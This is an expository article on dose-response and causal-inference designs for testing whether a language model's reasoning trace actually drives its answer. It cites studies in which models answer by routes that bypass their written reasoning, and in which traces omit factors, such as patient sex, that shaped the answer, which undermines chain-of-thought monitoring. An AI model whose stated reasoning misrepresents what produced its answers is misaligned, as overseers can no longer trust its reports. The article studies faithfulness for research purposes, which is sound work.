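# Dose-response designs for testing whether a language model's intermediate computation causally matters

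## Why a reasoning trace that matches the answer may not have produced it

A language model can write sound reasoning and give the right answer, yet have reached that answer some other way. Researchers therefore need to test whether the model's intermediate computation affects its answer. Intermediate computation is the material a model produces or receives on the way to an answer, which can be written reasoning, the numbers inside the network, passages from a search, or the output of a calculator or other program. In a dose-response design, a method borrowed from pharmacology, the experimenter alters this material by measured amounts and records how the answer changes at each amount.

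In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus an exam question about a man with bladder cancer who develops tinnitus after chemotherapy. The model first wrote that tinnitus and hearing loss after chemotherapy pointed to a drug that harms the ear, so the drug was cisplatin, and then that cisplatin forms platinum-DNA adducts. It correctly answered D, and it still answered D when either of these two steps was deleted on its own. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed the model's answer less than 2% of the time.

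Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. They may be right, but both steps name cisplatin, so whichever step remained could have been enough to produce the answer. Only deleting both steps would show whether the model needed either. On easy questions, models often give the same answer with all the written reasoning deleted. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a large model on simple school science questions, and it scored 96% both with and without written reasoning. When a model reaches its answer by a route outside the written reasoning, this is called bypass.

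### How information reaches the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the same loop produces step-by-step reasoning, because a request for reasoning makes reasoning the likely next text. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its trace, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad.

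A trace can carry information because every later token depends on the text before it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The trace works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Once the trace contains the 13, the network only has to add three numbers. Writing out the steps helps because a network runs a fixed number of layers for each token, and a long calculation may not fit in them.

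How much a reasoning trace helps depends on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that Qwen-7B solved 23.1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K without a trace and 91.1% with one, but scored 90.5% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge either way. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on tasks it calls maximally serial, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its trace, and that no training can change this.

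Barez and colleagues describe another version of the triangle problem, in which the trace gives the hypotenuse as 16 and then, with no correction, uses 13 in the addition. The 13 came from computation that the trace doesn't show. Such computation takes place in the hidden activations, the arrays of numbers that the network calculates for each token at each layer. Activations from earlier tokens feed into the processing of later ones, so they can carry an answer that the trace has not yet stated.

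In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a model's final choice from its activations. They asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe pointed to option B with over 90% confidence from the start. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. A probe shows only that the answer is present in the activations, and the network might not use it. But when they interrupted traces and demanded an immediate answer, the model's answers were already highly accurate on recall questions of this kind.

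Two other carriers bring in text from outside the model. Retrieved context is text that a search system finds and adds to the model's input. A tool call is a request, written by the model in a set format, for another program to run, and the program's result is then added to the input. The network processes both as ordinary tokens. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore treat an altered reasoning step as a stand-in for a bad tool result or a misleading document, since in each case the model must continue from a mistake it did not write. The model can bypass these carriers too. For example, it can name the capital of France without using a retrieved encyclopedia passage.

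Experimenters also have to know whether they are altering the model's activations, its raw trace, or the summary that some providers release in place of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Editing a summary does not change what the model wrote.

### The question as a common cause

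A causal graph of the question, trace and answer can have three arrows: question → trace, trace → answer, and question → answer. An arrow means that changing the first item while holding the rest fixed would change the second. Without the arrow from trace to answer, the two would still agree most of the time because the same network produced both from the same question, just as two thermometers in one room agree without affecting each other. We should therefore expect correct traces to accompany correct answers whether or not the trace affects the answer.

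Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, made an early attempt to work out which causal arrows exist in practice. They ran two kinds of test on each of the 24 pairings of four models with six tasks. The first kept the instruction fixed and replaced the trace with either a correct solution or a corrupted one. The second kept the trace fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a wrong suggestion to it.

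| Graph | What affects the answer | Pairs out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The trace only | 4 |
| Common cause | The instruction only | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | 5 |

On long addition, GPT-3.5 fit the common-cause pattern, in which the instruction influences both the trace and the answer. It scored 78.2% with its own traces, 76.8% with perfect ones and 76.4% with traces full of random digits. A wrong suggestion in the instruction, with the trace unchanged, lowered the score to 22.8%. On GSM8K, the same model behaved like a causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer through the trace. Perfect traces raised its score from 74.2% to 100%, corrupted ones cut it to 1.8%, and changes to the instruction made almost no difference. The causal graph therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a result on one task is little guide to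 the graph on another.

These are old models, and the categories need careful interpretation. Bao and colleagues counted an arrow as present only if its effect was statistically significant, so they could have missed weak ones. They also varied the wording around the question but never the question itself. An answer that came straight from the question would therefore be classified as "isolation", even though it bypasses the trace entirely.

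### Observing and intervening

An observational study collects a model's traces and answers and checks whether they match, while an intervention replaces the trace with one the experimenter chooses and leaves everything else unchanged. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces a navigation model's reasoning with a fixed passage about a right-turn exit. The images, task instructions and model parameters stay the same, so any change in the decision is due to the passage.

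Checking whether a model's answer agrees with its working can give a very different result from editing the working and asking again. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write out structured working from which a fixed rule yields the answer. In one task, the model follows a short Python function step by step, noting the value of each variable, and then states the output. Qwen3-235B's output agreed with its own working 74% of the time. When Somov and colleagues edited values in the working and asked again, the output agreed with the edited working only 17% of the time. Their explanation is that a strong model can compute the output from the code, which is still in view, and checking for agreement alone would not have revealed this second route.

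Interventions can also show that a trace strongly affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used requests for which models nearly always include one expected name, such as a request to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item 99.7% of the time. Inserting a sentence about avoiding that item into its trace reduced the figure to 26.4%.

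Dose-response designs measure reliance, the degree to which the answer would change if the intermediate computation were different. They do not measure disclosure, which is whether the trace mentions the factors that drove the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found reliance without disclosure on a hard medical diagnosis task. They selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so its correct answers depended on the trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in those cases, and the traces almost never mentioned its influence. A trace that omits a factor may still have affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that hints in a prompt can act through a trace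 that never mentions them. A model could therefore score high on reliance even if its trace left out the reason a reader most wanted to know.

### What a single ablation leaves open

An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. The simplest ablation of a reasoning trace is to delete all of it and ask the model for the answer again. Whether the answer changes or stays the same, the result has more than one explanation.

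If the answer changes when the trace is deleted or garbled, the trace may have held something the model needed, or the edit may have broken the format. An empty or garbled trace is unlike anything the model meets in ordinary use, and the answer may have changed because the input was off-distribution. Lanham and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they replaced traces with rows of dots. Accuracy on two of their tasks fell slightly as the rows grew longer, and they suggested that the model had not seen such sequences in training.

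The format of a worked solution can also make its final reasoning steps seem more important than they are. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked GSM8K solutions that ended with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of these solutions reduced the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line, kept all the reasoning and repeated the corruption, accuracy fell by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

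If the answer stays the same when the trace is removed, the model may never have used the trace, or it may have used it the first time and then, without it, solved the problem again from the question. Reliance concerns what would happen if the trace were changed or removed, so a model with a good fallback counts as having low reliance even if its original answer came from the trace.

A model can more easily fall back on another way of reaching the answer when the problem is easy. Jia and Mu tried to limit such fallbacks by writing an error into one step, cutting everything after it and making the model continue within the same turn, so that it couldn't start over in a new one. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, when the same kinds of verbal error were used on both. More capable models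 have more ways to fall back. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, with all reasoning before the answer blocked. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website summarises the result as a 50% success rate on three-minute problems. It is therefore risky to read much into a single deletion on any question that a person could answer in a few minutes.

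### Dose and response

Pharmacologists face a similar problem. Suppose a researcher gives rats one large dose of a possible painkiller, and they stop pulling their feet away from a hot plate. The drug may have dulled their pain, or it may have sedated them. So the researcher gives different groups 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 milligrams per kilogram, and records how soon they pull away and how well they can walk. Sedation is a poor explanation if rats given 3 milligrams per kilogram walk normally but tolerate the heat for longer, and a good one if the rats pull away as quickly as usual until the dose at which they fall over.

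The dose is the amount of a drug given, and the response is the outcome at each dose. A curve through the results shows the drug's efficacy (the size of its greatest effect) and its potency (the dose needed for half that effect, called the EC50).

For a language model the dose might be the number of steps removed, the scale of the noise added to activations or the size of an error in a tool result. The response might be accuracy, agreement with the original answer or the probability of that answer. Lanham and colleagues, for instance, cut traces off one sentence at a time. The two-step cisplatin trace allows three doses, since zero, one or two steps can be deleted. If the model still answered D with either step deleted but not with both deleted, either step was enough on its own. If it still answered D with both deleted, it could reach that answer without them.

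Even one extra dose can change the conclusion. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often settles around the middle of a trace, and that the text after that point seems to do little. As a check, they changed some of the numbers in that later text, using traces that the model gpt-oss-20b had written for competition mathematics problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the original answer survived in 95% of runs, and a researcher who stopped there would call the later text inert. With 50% changed, it survived in only 72%. (When they kept just the text up to the settling point and changed numbers there, survival was 61% and then 27%.)

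So the later text may matter a little after all, or the heavier dose may do separate harm, for example by garbling a restatement of the answer like the one Garcia's model copied. We can't tell which from the curve alone, because both the damage and the loss of content grow with the dose. Separating them requires a second curve from a sham intervention that disturbs the text as much as the real one at each dose but leaves the relevant content intact.

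## What a dose-response curve estimates

Suppose an experimenter deletes some of the steps in a trace that a model wrote for an exam question. Let the dose d be the share of steps deleted. The potential outcome Y(d) is the response the experimenter would record at that dose, for example 1 if the model keeps its original answer and 0 if it changes it. Every question has a potential outcome for every dose, including doses that nobody tries.

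Averaging Y(d) over all the questions gives E[Y(d)], the average dose-response function. *Fast convergence rates for dose-response estimation* (Bonvini and Kennedy, 2026) defines it as the expected outcome if everyone in the population took the same level of treatment. The plotted curve estimates this function. The contrast between two doses, E[Y(d₂)] − E[Y(d₁)], is the average change in the response when the dose goes from d₁ to d₂. In Scalena and colleagues' test of late text, for instance, the contrast between changing 20% and 50% of the numbers was −23 percentage points.

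An experimenter can return a language model to exactly the same starting point and try every dose on the same question, whereas a doctor cannot see how one patient would have fared both with and without a drug. If the model samples its tokens at random, two runs at the same dose can give different answers, so the experimenter repeats each dose and averages the results. This randomness is also why a curve can start below 100% at a dose of zero, since a model sometimes changes its answer when asked again, even with its own trace intact.

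### Assigned doses and natural ones

If the experimenter assigns doses at random, or gives every question every dose, the questions at one dose differ from those at another at most by chance. The mean response at dose d then estimates E[Y(d)] without adjustment.

When a researcher has only a log of traces and answers, in which trace length varied on its own, treating length as the dose and plotting accuracy against it can mislead, because hard questions may lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. For example, suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy, regardless of trace length. If it writes short traces for 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones, and long traces for the rest, its accuracy is 82% with short traces and 58% with long ones, even though length has no effect. Calculating accuracy separately for easy and hard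 questions at each length, then averaging the two equally, gives 70% for both lengths.

Real questions differ in many ways, so there may be few with the same features x to compare. The generalized propensity score reduces those features to a single number:

r(d, x) = f(d | x)

Here f(d | x) is the probability density of dose d for a question with features x. To estimate the curve at 500 tokens, the researcher first fits a model that predicts trace length from the features, which gives a score r(500, x) for every question. The researcher then estimates how accuracy varies with this score among traces of about 500 tokens, uses that relationship to predict accuracy for every question, and averages the predictions. Graham, McCoy and Stephens (2015), in *Doubly robust dose-response estimation for continuous treatments*, combine the score with a regression of the response on dose and features.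 Their estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it approaches the true curve as the sample grows if either the score or the regression is correct.

Neither method helps with a feature the researcher didn't measure, such as how hard a question is for a particular model. Subject, length and human difficulty ratings capture that difficulty only partly. Random assignment deals with both measured and unmeasured features, which is a strong reason to edit traces instead of analyzing logs.

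Bonvini and Kennedy point out that even an ideal randomized study has to fit a curve through scattered points when the dose can take any value on a scale, as the size of the noise added to activations can. The error in such a curve shrinks more slowly with sample size than the error in a simple average. Using five fixed doses with many questions at each avoids this problem, but the experimenter then learns nothing about the effects of the doses in between.

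### Consistency, and the many ways to remove two steps

Causal consistency is the assumption that the response recorded at dose d equals Y(d). This makes sense only if "dose d" refers to one thing, or if the differences between its versions don't matter. For example, if the dose is the number of steps removed from a ten-step trace, a dose of two has 45 versions, one for each pair of steps.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss the same problem with surgery, where the outcome may depend on which surgeon operates. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome of treatment a in version k, so each surgeon has a separate potential outcome. They prove that the ordinary estimate still has a causal meaning when a study ignores the versions. The estimate compares average outcomes under each treatment when each patient gets the version they would have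 received in the study. Researchers must also adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and its version in an observational study, but not in a randomized one, which has no such common causes.

For traces, this means the rule for choosing steps is part of the dose. Suppose that two of the ten steps state a crucial fact, and that either is enough for the answer, as may have been true of the two cisplatin steps. An experimenter who deletes pairs at random removes both crucial steps in one case out of 45, so about 2% of answers change. Another experimenter uses truncation, cutting the trace off after a given step and asking for the answer at once. If the crucial steps come last, cutting the final two changes every answer. Both experimenters would correctly report their result as the effect of removing two steps. Unlike many hospital researchers, the experimenter always knows which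 version each question received and can report the results for each version separately.

Merging doses into one category puts several versions of the treatment under the same label. Hejazi, Díaz and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Estimation of Modified Treatment Policy Effects*, warn that dividing a continuous treatment into categories can violate consistency, because assigning someone to a range of values is rarely a well-defined intervention. If a researcher groups all deletions from 10% to 40% as "low", the result depends on how many traces lost each amount. A second laboratory with a different mix could get a different effect for the same label.

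The notation Y(d) also assumes that the dose given to one question does not affect the response to another. Running each question in a separate conversation ensures this. If several questions share a conversation, the assumption may fail because the model can read the earlier edited traces.

### Positivity, and traces that would never occur

Positivity means that every question has some chance of receiving every dose. *VCNet and Functional Targeted Regularization for Learning Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2021) states it as a lower limit on the density of each dose: f(d | x) ≥ c for some constant c > 0, for every dose d and all features x.

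Random assignment guarantees positivity only for doses that every trace can receive, and a four-step trace cannot have six steps deleted. If the experimenter drops short traces at high doses, the curve at those doses describes only the questions that led to long traces, which may be the hard ones. Setting the dose as a percentage of each trace avoids most of this problem. Hejazi and colleagues study interventions of this kind, which shift or scale the value that each subject would naturally have had. These interventions need a weaker form of positivity because they assign only values close to ones that could have occurred.

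Their version of the condition also helps to define an off-distribution input, because it rules out interventions that produce values with no chance of arising naturally. Applied to traces, it would require every altered trace to be one the model might have written for that question. Lanham and colleagues' rows of dots fail this test. Showing the model dots still has a causal effect on its answer, but that effect may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered had it reasoned differently. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so in practice the question is how improbable an altered trace is. Heavier doses will often be less probable, and when they are, the far end of the curve is the hardest part to interpret.

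### Direct and indirect effects

So far the dose has been a change to the trace. An experimenter can also change the prompt and ask how much of the effect on the answer goes through the trace, which epidemiologists call mediation. For example, the change might be a hint that the answer is B, and the response might be the share of answers that are B. If 1 denotes the prompt with the hint and 0 the prompt without it, then M(1) and M(0) are the traces the model writes in each case, and Y(1, M(0)) is the response when the prompt contains the hint but the trace is the one written without it.

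| Effect | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 70% − 20% = 50 points |
| Controlled direct effect at trace m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | Depends on m |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 30% − 20% = 10 points |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 50% − 20% = 30 points |

The two direct effects differ in which trace they hold fixed. A controlled direct effect uses a trace m that the experimenter chooses, and the natural direct effect uses the trace the model would have written without the hint. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that works only alongside aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If we hold aspirin at the patient's untreated level, which is none, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct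 effect is zero. If we give the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect isn't zero. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland had defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect".

In the invented example, the direct and indirect effects add up to 40 points, but the total effect is 50. The other 10 points arise only when the hint is in both the prompt and the trace. Pearl shows that the two effects always add up to the total in linear models, but that in general the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Removing the hint's trace while leaving the hint in the prompt lowers the response from 70% to 30%, so the reverse indirect effect is −40, and 10 − (−40) = 50. The share of the effect that goes through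 the trace is therefore 60% (30 points out of 50) when researchers add the hint's trace to a prompt without the hint, and 80% (40 out of 50) when they remove it from a prompt with the hint.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Pearl notes that a researcher would have to test the same patients twice, once untreated to see how much aspirin they take, and once treated while taking that same amount. This is routine with a language model. The experimenter runs the prompt without the hint, saves the trace, then adds the hint and pastes the saved trace back in. Bao and colleagues measured a direct effect by adding wrong suggestions to an instruction while keeping the trace fixed.

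### Frozen and regenerated continuations

The same formulas apply inside a trace. Let s be a step as the model wrote it, s′ an altered version, and L(s) the text the model writes after s. In a frozen continuation, the experimenter replaces s with s′ but keeps L(s). In a regenerated continuation, the model writes new text, L(s′), after s′.

| Design | Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
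| Regenerated continuation | E[Y(s′, L(s′))] − E[Y(s, L(s))] | Total effect of the step |
| Frozen continuation | E[Y(s′, L(s))] − E[Y(s, L(s))] | Natural direct effect of the step |
| Cut after the step, then ask | E[Y(s′, nothing)] − E[Y(s, nothing)] | Controlled direct effect with no later text |
| Original step with later text from the altered run | E[Y(s, L(s′))] − E[Y(s, L(s))] | Natural indirect effect of the step |

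A step's direct and total effects can differ greatly, as the triangle problem shows. Suppose an experimenter changes the hypotenuse in the trace from 13 to 16. If the rest of the trace is frozen, the next line still reads 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and the model may answer 30. If the model regenerates the rest, it may write 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 and answer 33. In that case, the step has no direct effect but a large total effect, because it affects the answer only through the next line. A researcher who used only frozen continuations would wrongly conclude that the hypotenuse didn't matter.

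Regenerating can also hide an effect. If the model corrects the false claim that the square root of 169 is 16 and still answers 30, the total effect is zero even though the altered step changed the text that followed. The experimenter can detect the correction by reading the new text, but not from the answer alone.

If a model samples its tokens, it would write a slightly different continuation even after the original step. The comparison group should therefore also get a fresh continuation, starting from the unaltered step. Otherwise the contrast mixes the effect of the alteration with the effect of rewriting. A frozen continuation is only one of the many texts that could have followed the original step. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes the natural direct effect as the result of changing the treatment while the intermediate variable still arises at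 random from its baseline distribution. For a trace, this would mean sampling several continuations of the original step and placing each of them after the altered one.

With a graded intervention, researchers can run both designs at every dose. The gap between the regenerated curve and the frozen one is the part of the effect that occurs through later text. The positivity problem is also more likely with frozen continuations, because a heavily edited step contradicts its original continuation in a way that the model might seldom produce unprompted.

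### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect does not distinguish a step the model needed from one that was merely sufficient. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts two of Pearl's quantities to make this distinction. Let y be the correct answer, S a trace and A(S) the answer it leads to. S′ is the same trace with one step replaced by a wrong or corrupted one and everything after it regenerated.

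Probability of necessity = P(A(S′) ≠ y | A(S) = y)

This is the chance that replacing the step would have made a right answer wrong. Sufficiency starts from a wrong answer instead. If S₀ is an empty or faulty trace, then:

Probability of sufficiency = P(A(S) = y | A(S₀) ≠ y)

Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for a whole trace. For a single step, S₀ can be a trace without the step and S the same trace with the step restored. They also define the joint probability P(A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y) that the original trace leads to the right answer, y, and the altered one doesn't. If the original trace always leads to the right answer, this simplifies to 1 − P(A(S′) = y), which an experimenter can estimate by regenerating the rest of the trace many times. If three of ten regenerated traces still led to the right answer, the estimate would be 0.7.

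Yu and colleagues used such scores to prune traces, dropping every step that scored below a threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, this shortened traces from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, it shortened traces only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. By this measure, most steps were unnecessary on the easy problems, but hardly any were on the hard ones. The pruning procedure had access to the correct answers, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show what a model would achieve without them. The scores also depend on a second model, which judges whether each new trace is coherent and logical as well as whether its answer is right. A new trace that reaches the right answer by poor reasoning can therefore count as a failure, which makes the replaced step look more necessary than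 it would if only the answer were judged.

Necessity also depends on what else is in the trace. If either of two steps is enough for the answer, deleting one has no effect, so each has a necessity of zero. Yu and colleagues require the new text to differ in meaning from the old, which can give the two steps different scores. The first may score high because replacing it also prevents the model from writing the second, while the second scores low because the first remains in place. An experimenter can avoid this asymmetry by deleting progressively more steps and recording when the answer changes.

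### What a gradient adds

The usual argument for testing several doses comes from epidemiology. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) proposed nine things to consider, none of them required, before concluding that an association is causal. The fifth was a "biological gradient, or dose-response curve". His example was lung cancer among British doctors, where annual deaths per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added a great deal to the evidence that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. A higher death rate among light smokers than heavy ones would have weakened the case.

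But a confounder that increases with the dose produces a gradient too. If heavier smokers also breathed more of some other carcinogen, deaths would rise with the number of cigarettes even if tobacco were harmless. Likewise, if the trace log above had many levels of difficulty instead of two, accuracy would fall smoothly as traces grew longer, but that would not be evidence that length did any harm.

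Paul Rosenbaum examined this problem in 2003 by considering a study's sensitivity to hidden bias, meaning how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association by itself. He concluded that a dose-response relationship may or may not make a study less sensitive, and that researchers can check this by analyzing the study's own data. *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004) proposes a way to measure how much such features of a study help to distinguish causal effects from hidden biases. *The cross-cut statistic and its sensitivity to bias in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2016) examines the common practice of dropping the middle doses and comparing only the highest with the lowest.

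Randomizing the dose prevents hidden confounding, so a gradient isn't needed to rule it out, and comparing two doses is enough to show that the intervention affects the answer. That comparison doesn't show why the answer changed. The middle doses are the most informative about this, because they can help distinguish a trace in which many steps repeat the same information from one with a single essential step, and both from general damage caused by the edit.

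### Three models with the same endpoints

In an invented example, three models keep their original answer 95% of the time with the full trace and 35% of the time with no trace. A researcher who only deleted whole traces would find a 60-point drop in each model and might conclude that all three use their traces in the same way. Deleting half of each trace, however, would produce drops of 30, 2 and 59 points.

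Suppose every trace has eight steps, the experimenter deletes steps at random, and the model must then answer at once. Suppose also that the answer depends on the trace in 60% of questions. We can then work out the curve each structure would produce and compare these curves with the results.

| Share of steps removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
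| Model B | 95 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 35 |
| Model C | 95 | 37 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Predicted if one step is essential | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Predicted if any one of five steps is enough | 95 | 95 | 95 | 89 | 35 |
| Predicted if six steps are all needed | 95 | 37 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Model A's straight line fits three explanations. Every step may contribute a little. A single step may be essential, since deleting a quarter of the steps at random removes that step a quarter of the time. Or the deletions may cause damage that grows in proportion to their number. The experimenter can separate these explanations on individual questions by deleting the steps of one trace one at a time, then repeating this in several different orders. If one step is essential, the answer changes whenever that step is deleted, however many others are left. If the cause is damage, the effect depends only on how many steps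 are missing. If every step contributes, the probability of the original answer should fall gradually, though some steps may count for more than others.

Redundancy is a natural explanation for Model B's result, but about five of the eight steps would each have to carry the needed information. If only two did, deleting six steps would remove both just over half the time, and the result at 75% deletion would be about 63 instead of 90. The model may instead work out the missing steps from the question and whatever remains of the trace. Another possibility is that the steps' content never mattered, and the model is disrupted by the empty space where its reasoning should be. A sham intervention that fills the space with irrelevant steps would test this.

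Model C can't depend on just one step, since that would leave it at 80 after the first dose. Its curve is close to the prediction for a long chain in which six of the eight steps are needed. But general damage could produce the same curve if any gap in the reasoning disrupts the model. Deleting only steps that are irrelevant to the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

The 35% that remains with no trace also has more than one possible source. The model may sometimes reach its answer without using the trace, and it may sometimes pick the same option by luck, which would happen a quarter of the time if it guessed among four options.

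These readings assume random deletion. If the experimenter had truncated the traces from the end, Model C's curve would fit a single essential step in the last quarter, such as the final line that Garcia's model copied. Model B's curve would fit an essential step in the first quarter, after which nothing else is needed. Model A's curve would fit an essential step that comes early for some questions and late for others.

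## Removing reasoning steps, from one to all

Later removal experiments build on a truncation test that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained as a helpful assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks that ranged from elementary-school science to algebra word problems. The procedure had five steps:

1. They asked the model to think step by step and sampled 100 traces for each question.
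2. After each trace, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded it as the original answer.
3. They split each trace into sentences. The average trace had four, and 89% had between three and six.
4. They cut the trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asked for the answer again in the same words each time.
5. At each cut, they recorded how often the new answer matched the original one.

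One question asked what share of an invented population owns at least four TVs, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its trace, the model restated the two figures in separate sentences, multiplied them in a third to get 7.2%, and then named choice D. If the model can't do the multiplication without writing it down, its answer should be unreliable when the trace is cut before the end of the third sentence.

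The response in this test is agreement with the original answer, not accuracy, so a model still counts as relying on a trace that leads it from a right answer to a wrong one.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarized each curve by its area over the curve (AOC). Suppose that a four-sentence trace produces these rates of agreement:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
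| Agreement with the original answer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Each sentence is a quarter of the trace, so the area under the curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as tall as the average of its two ends:

0.25 × (0.475 + 0.625 + 0.775 + 0.925) = 0.70

The AOC is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For a task whose traces vary in length, Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each length and averaged them, weighting each by the share of traces of that length.

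| Task | AOC | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
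| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on each of the last three tasks. Lanham and colleagues reported little correlation between the AOC and the accuracy the traces added. The correlation across all eight tasks is actually about 0.7, but it is about −0.1 without AQuA.

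A small gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a model ignores its traces. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task has the second-highest AOC. If traces corrected 20 answers out of 100 and spoiled 19, accuracy would rise by one point even though 39 answers changed.

The AOC also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Agreement of 0, 0.30, 1, 1 and 1 gives an AOC of 0.30 too, but here removing the last two sentences changes no answers. The maximum AOC depends on the number of sentences. Even if every cut changed every answer, a three-sentence trace would score 0.83 and a six-sentence one 0.92, because agreement always rises to 1 in the last strip.

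*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the same area to compare three ways of prompting a model. The area was 10.8 out of 100 for ordinary traces and 11.7 when the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them all in one conversation. It was 20.5 when the model answered each subquestion in a separate conversation, without seeing the original question. Accuracy in the three conditions was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8%, so the method whose answers relied most on the reasoning was also the least accurate.

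### Confidence instead of agreement

Agreement changes only when another answer overtakes the original one. If a cut lowers the model's probability for its original answer from 95% to 55%, agreement stays perfect, although the model has lost much of its confidence. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure this loss directly. For a question q, a trace r and an original answer a, the effect of removing step i and everything after it is:

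log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

In the example, this is log(0.95/0.55), or about 0.55. They tested three small models that they had fine-tuned only for accuracy. On GSM8K, the average drop was 3.95 for Mistral-7B, 3.47 for Qwen3-8B and 2.54 for Qwen3-4B. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the drops were 0.21, 0.15 and 0.15. A drop of 3.95 means the original answer became about 52 times less likely, and a drop of 0.15 means about 1.2 times less likely.

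The measure has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. A fall from 90% to 0.01% scores 9.1, as much as 16 or 17 falls from 95% to 55% combined. Such large drops may also be a sign of damage. Swaroop and colleagues replaced steps with irrelevant facts, had the model continue, and found that traces with a drop above 8 were typically incoherent.

### Truncating long traces

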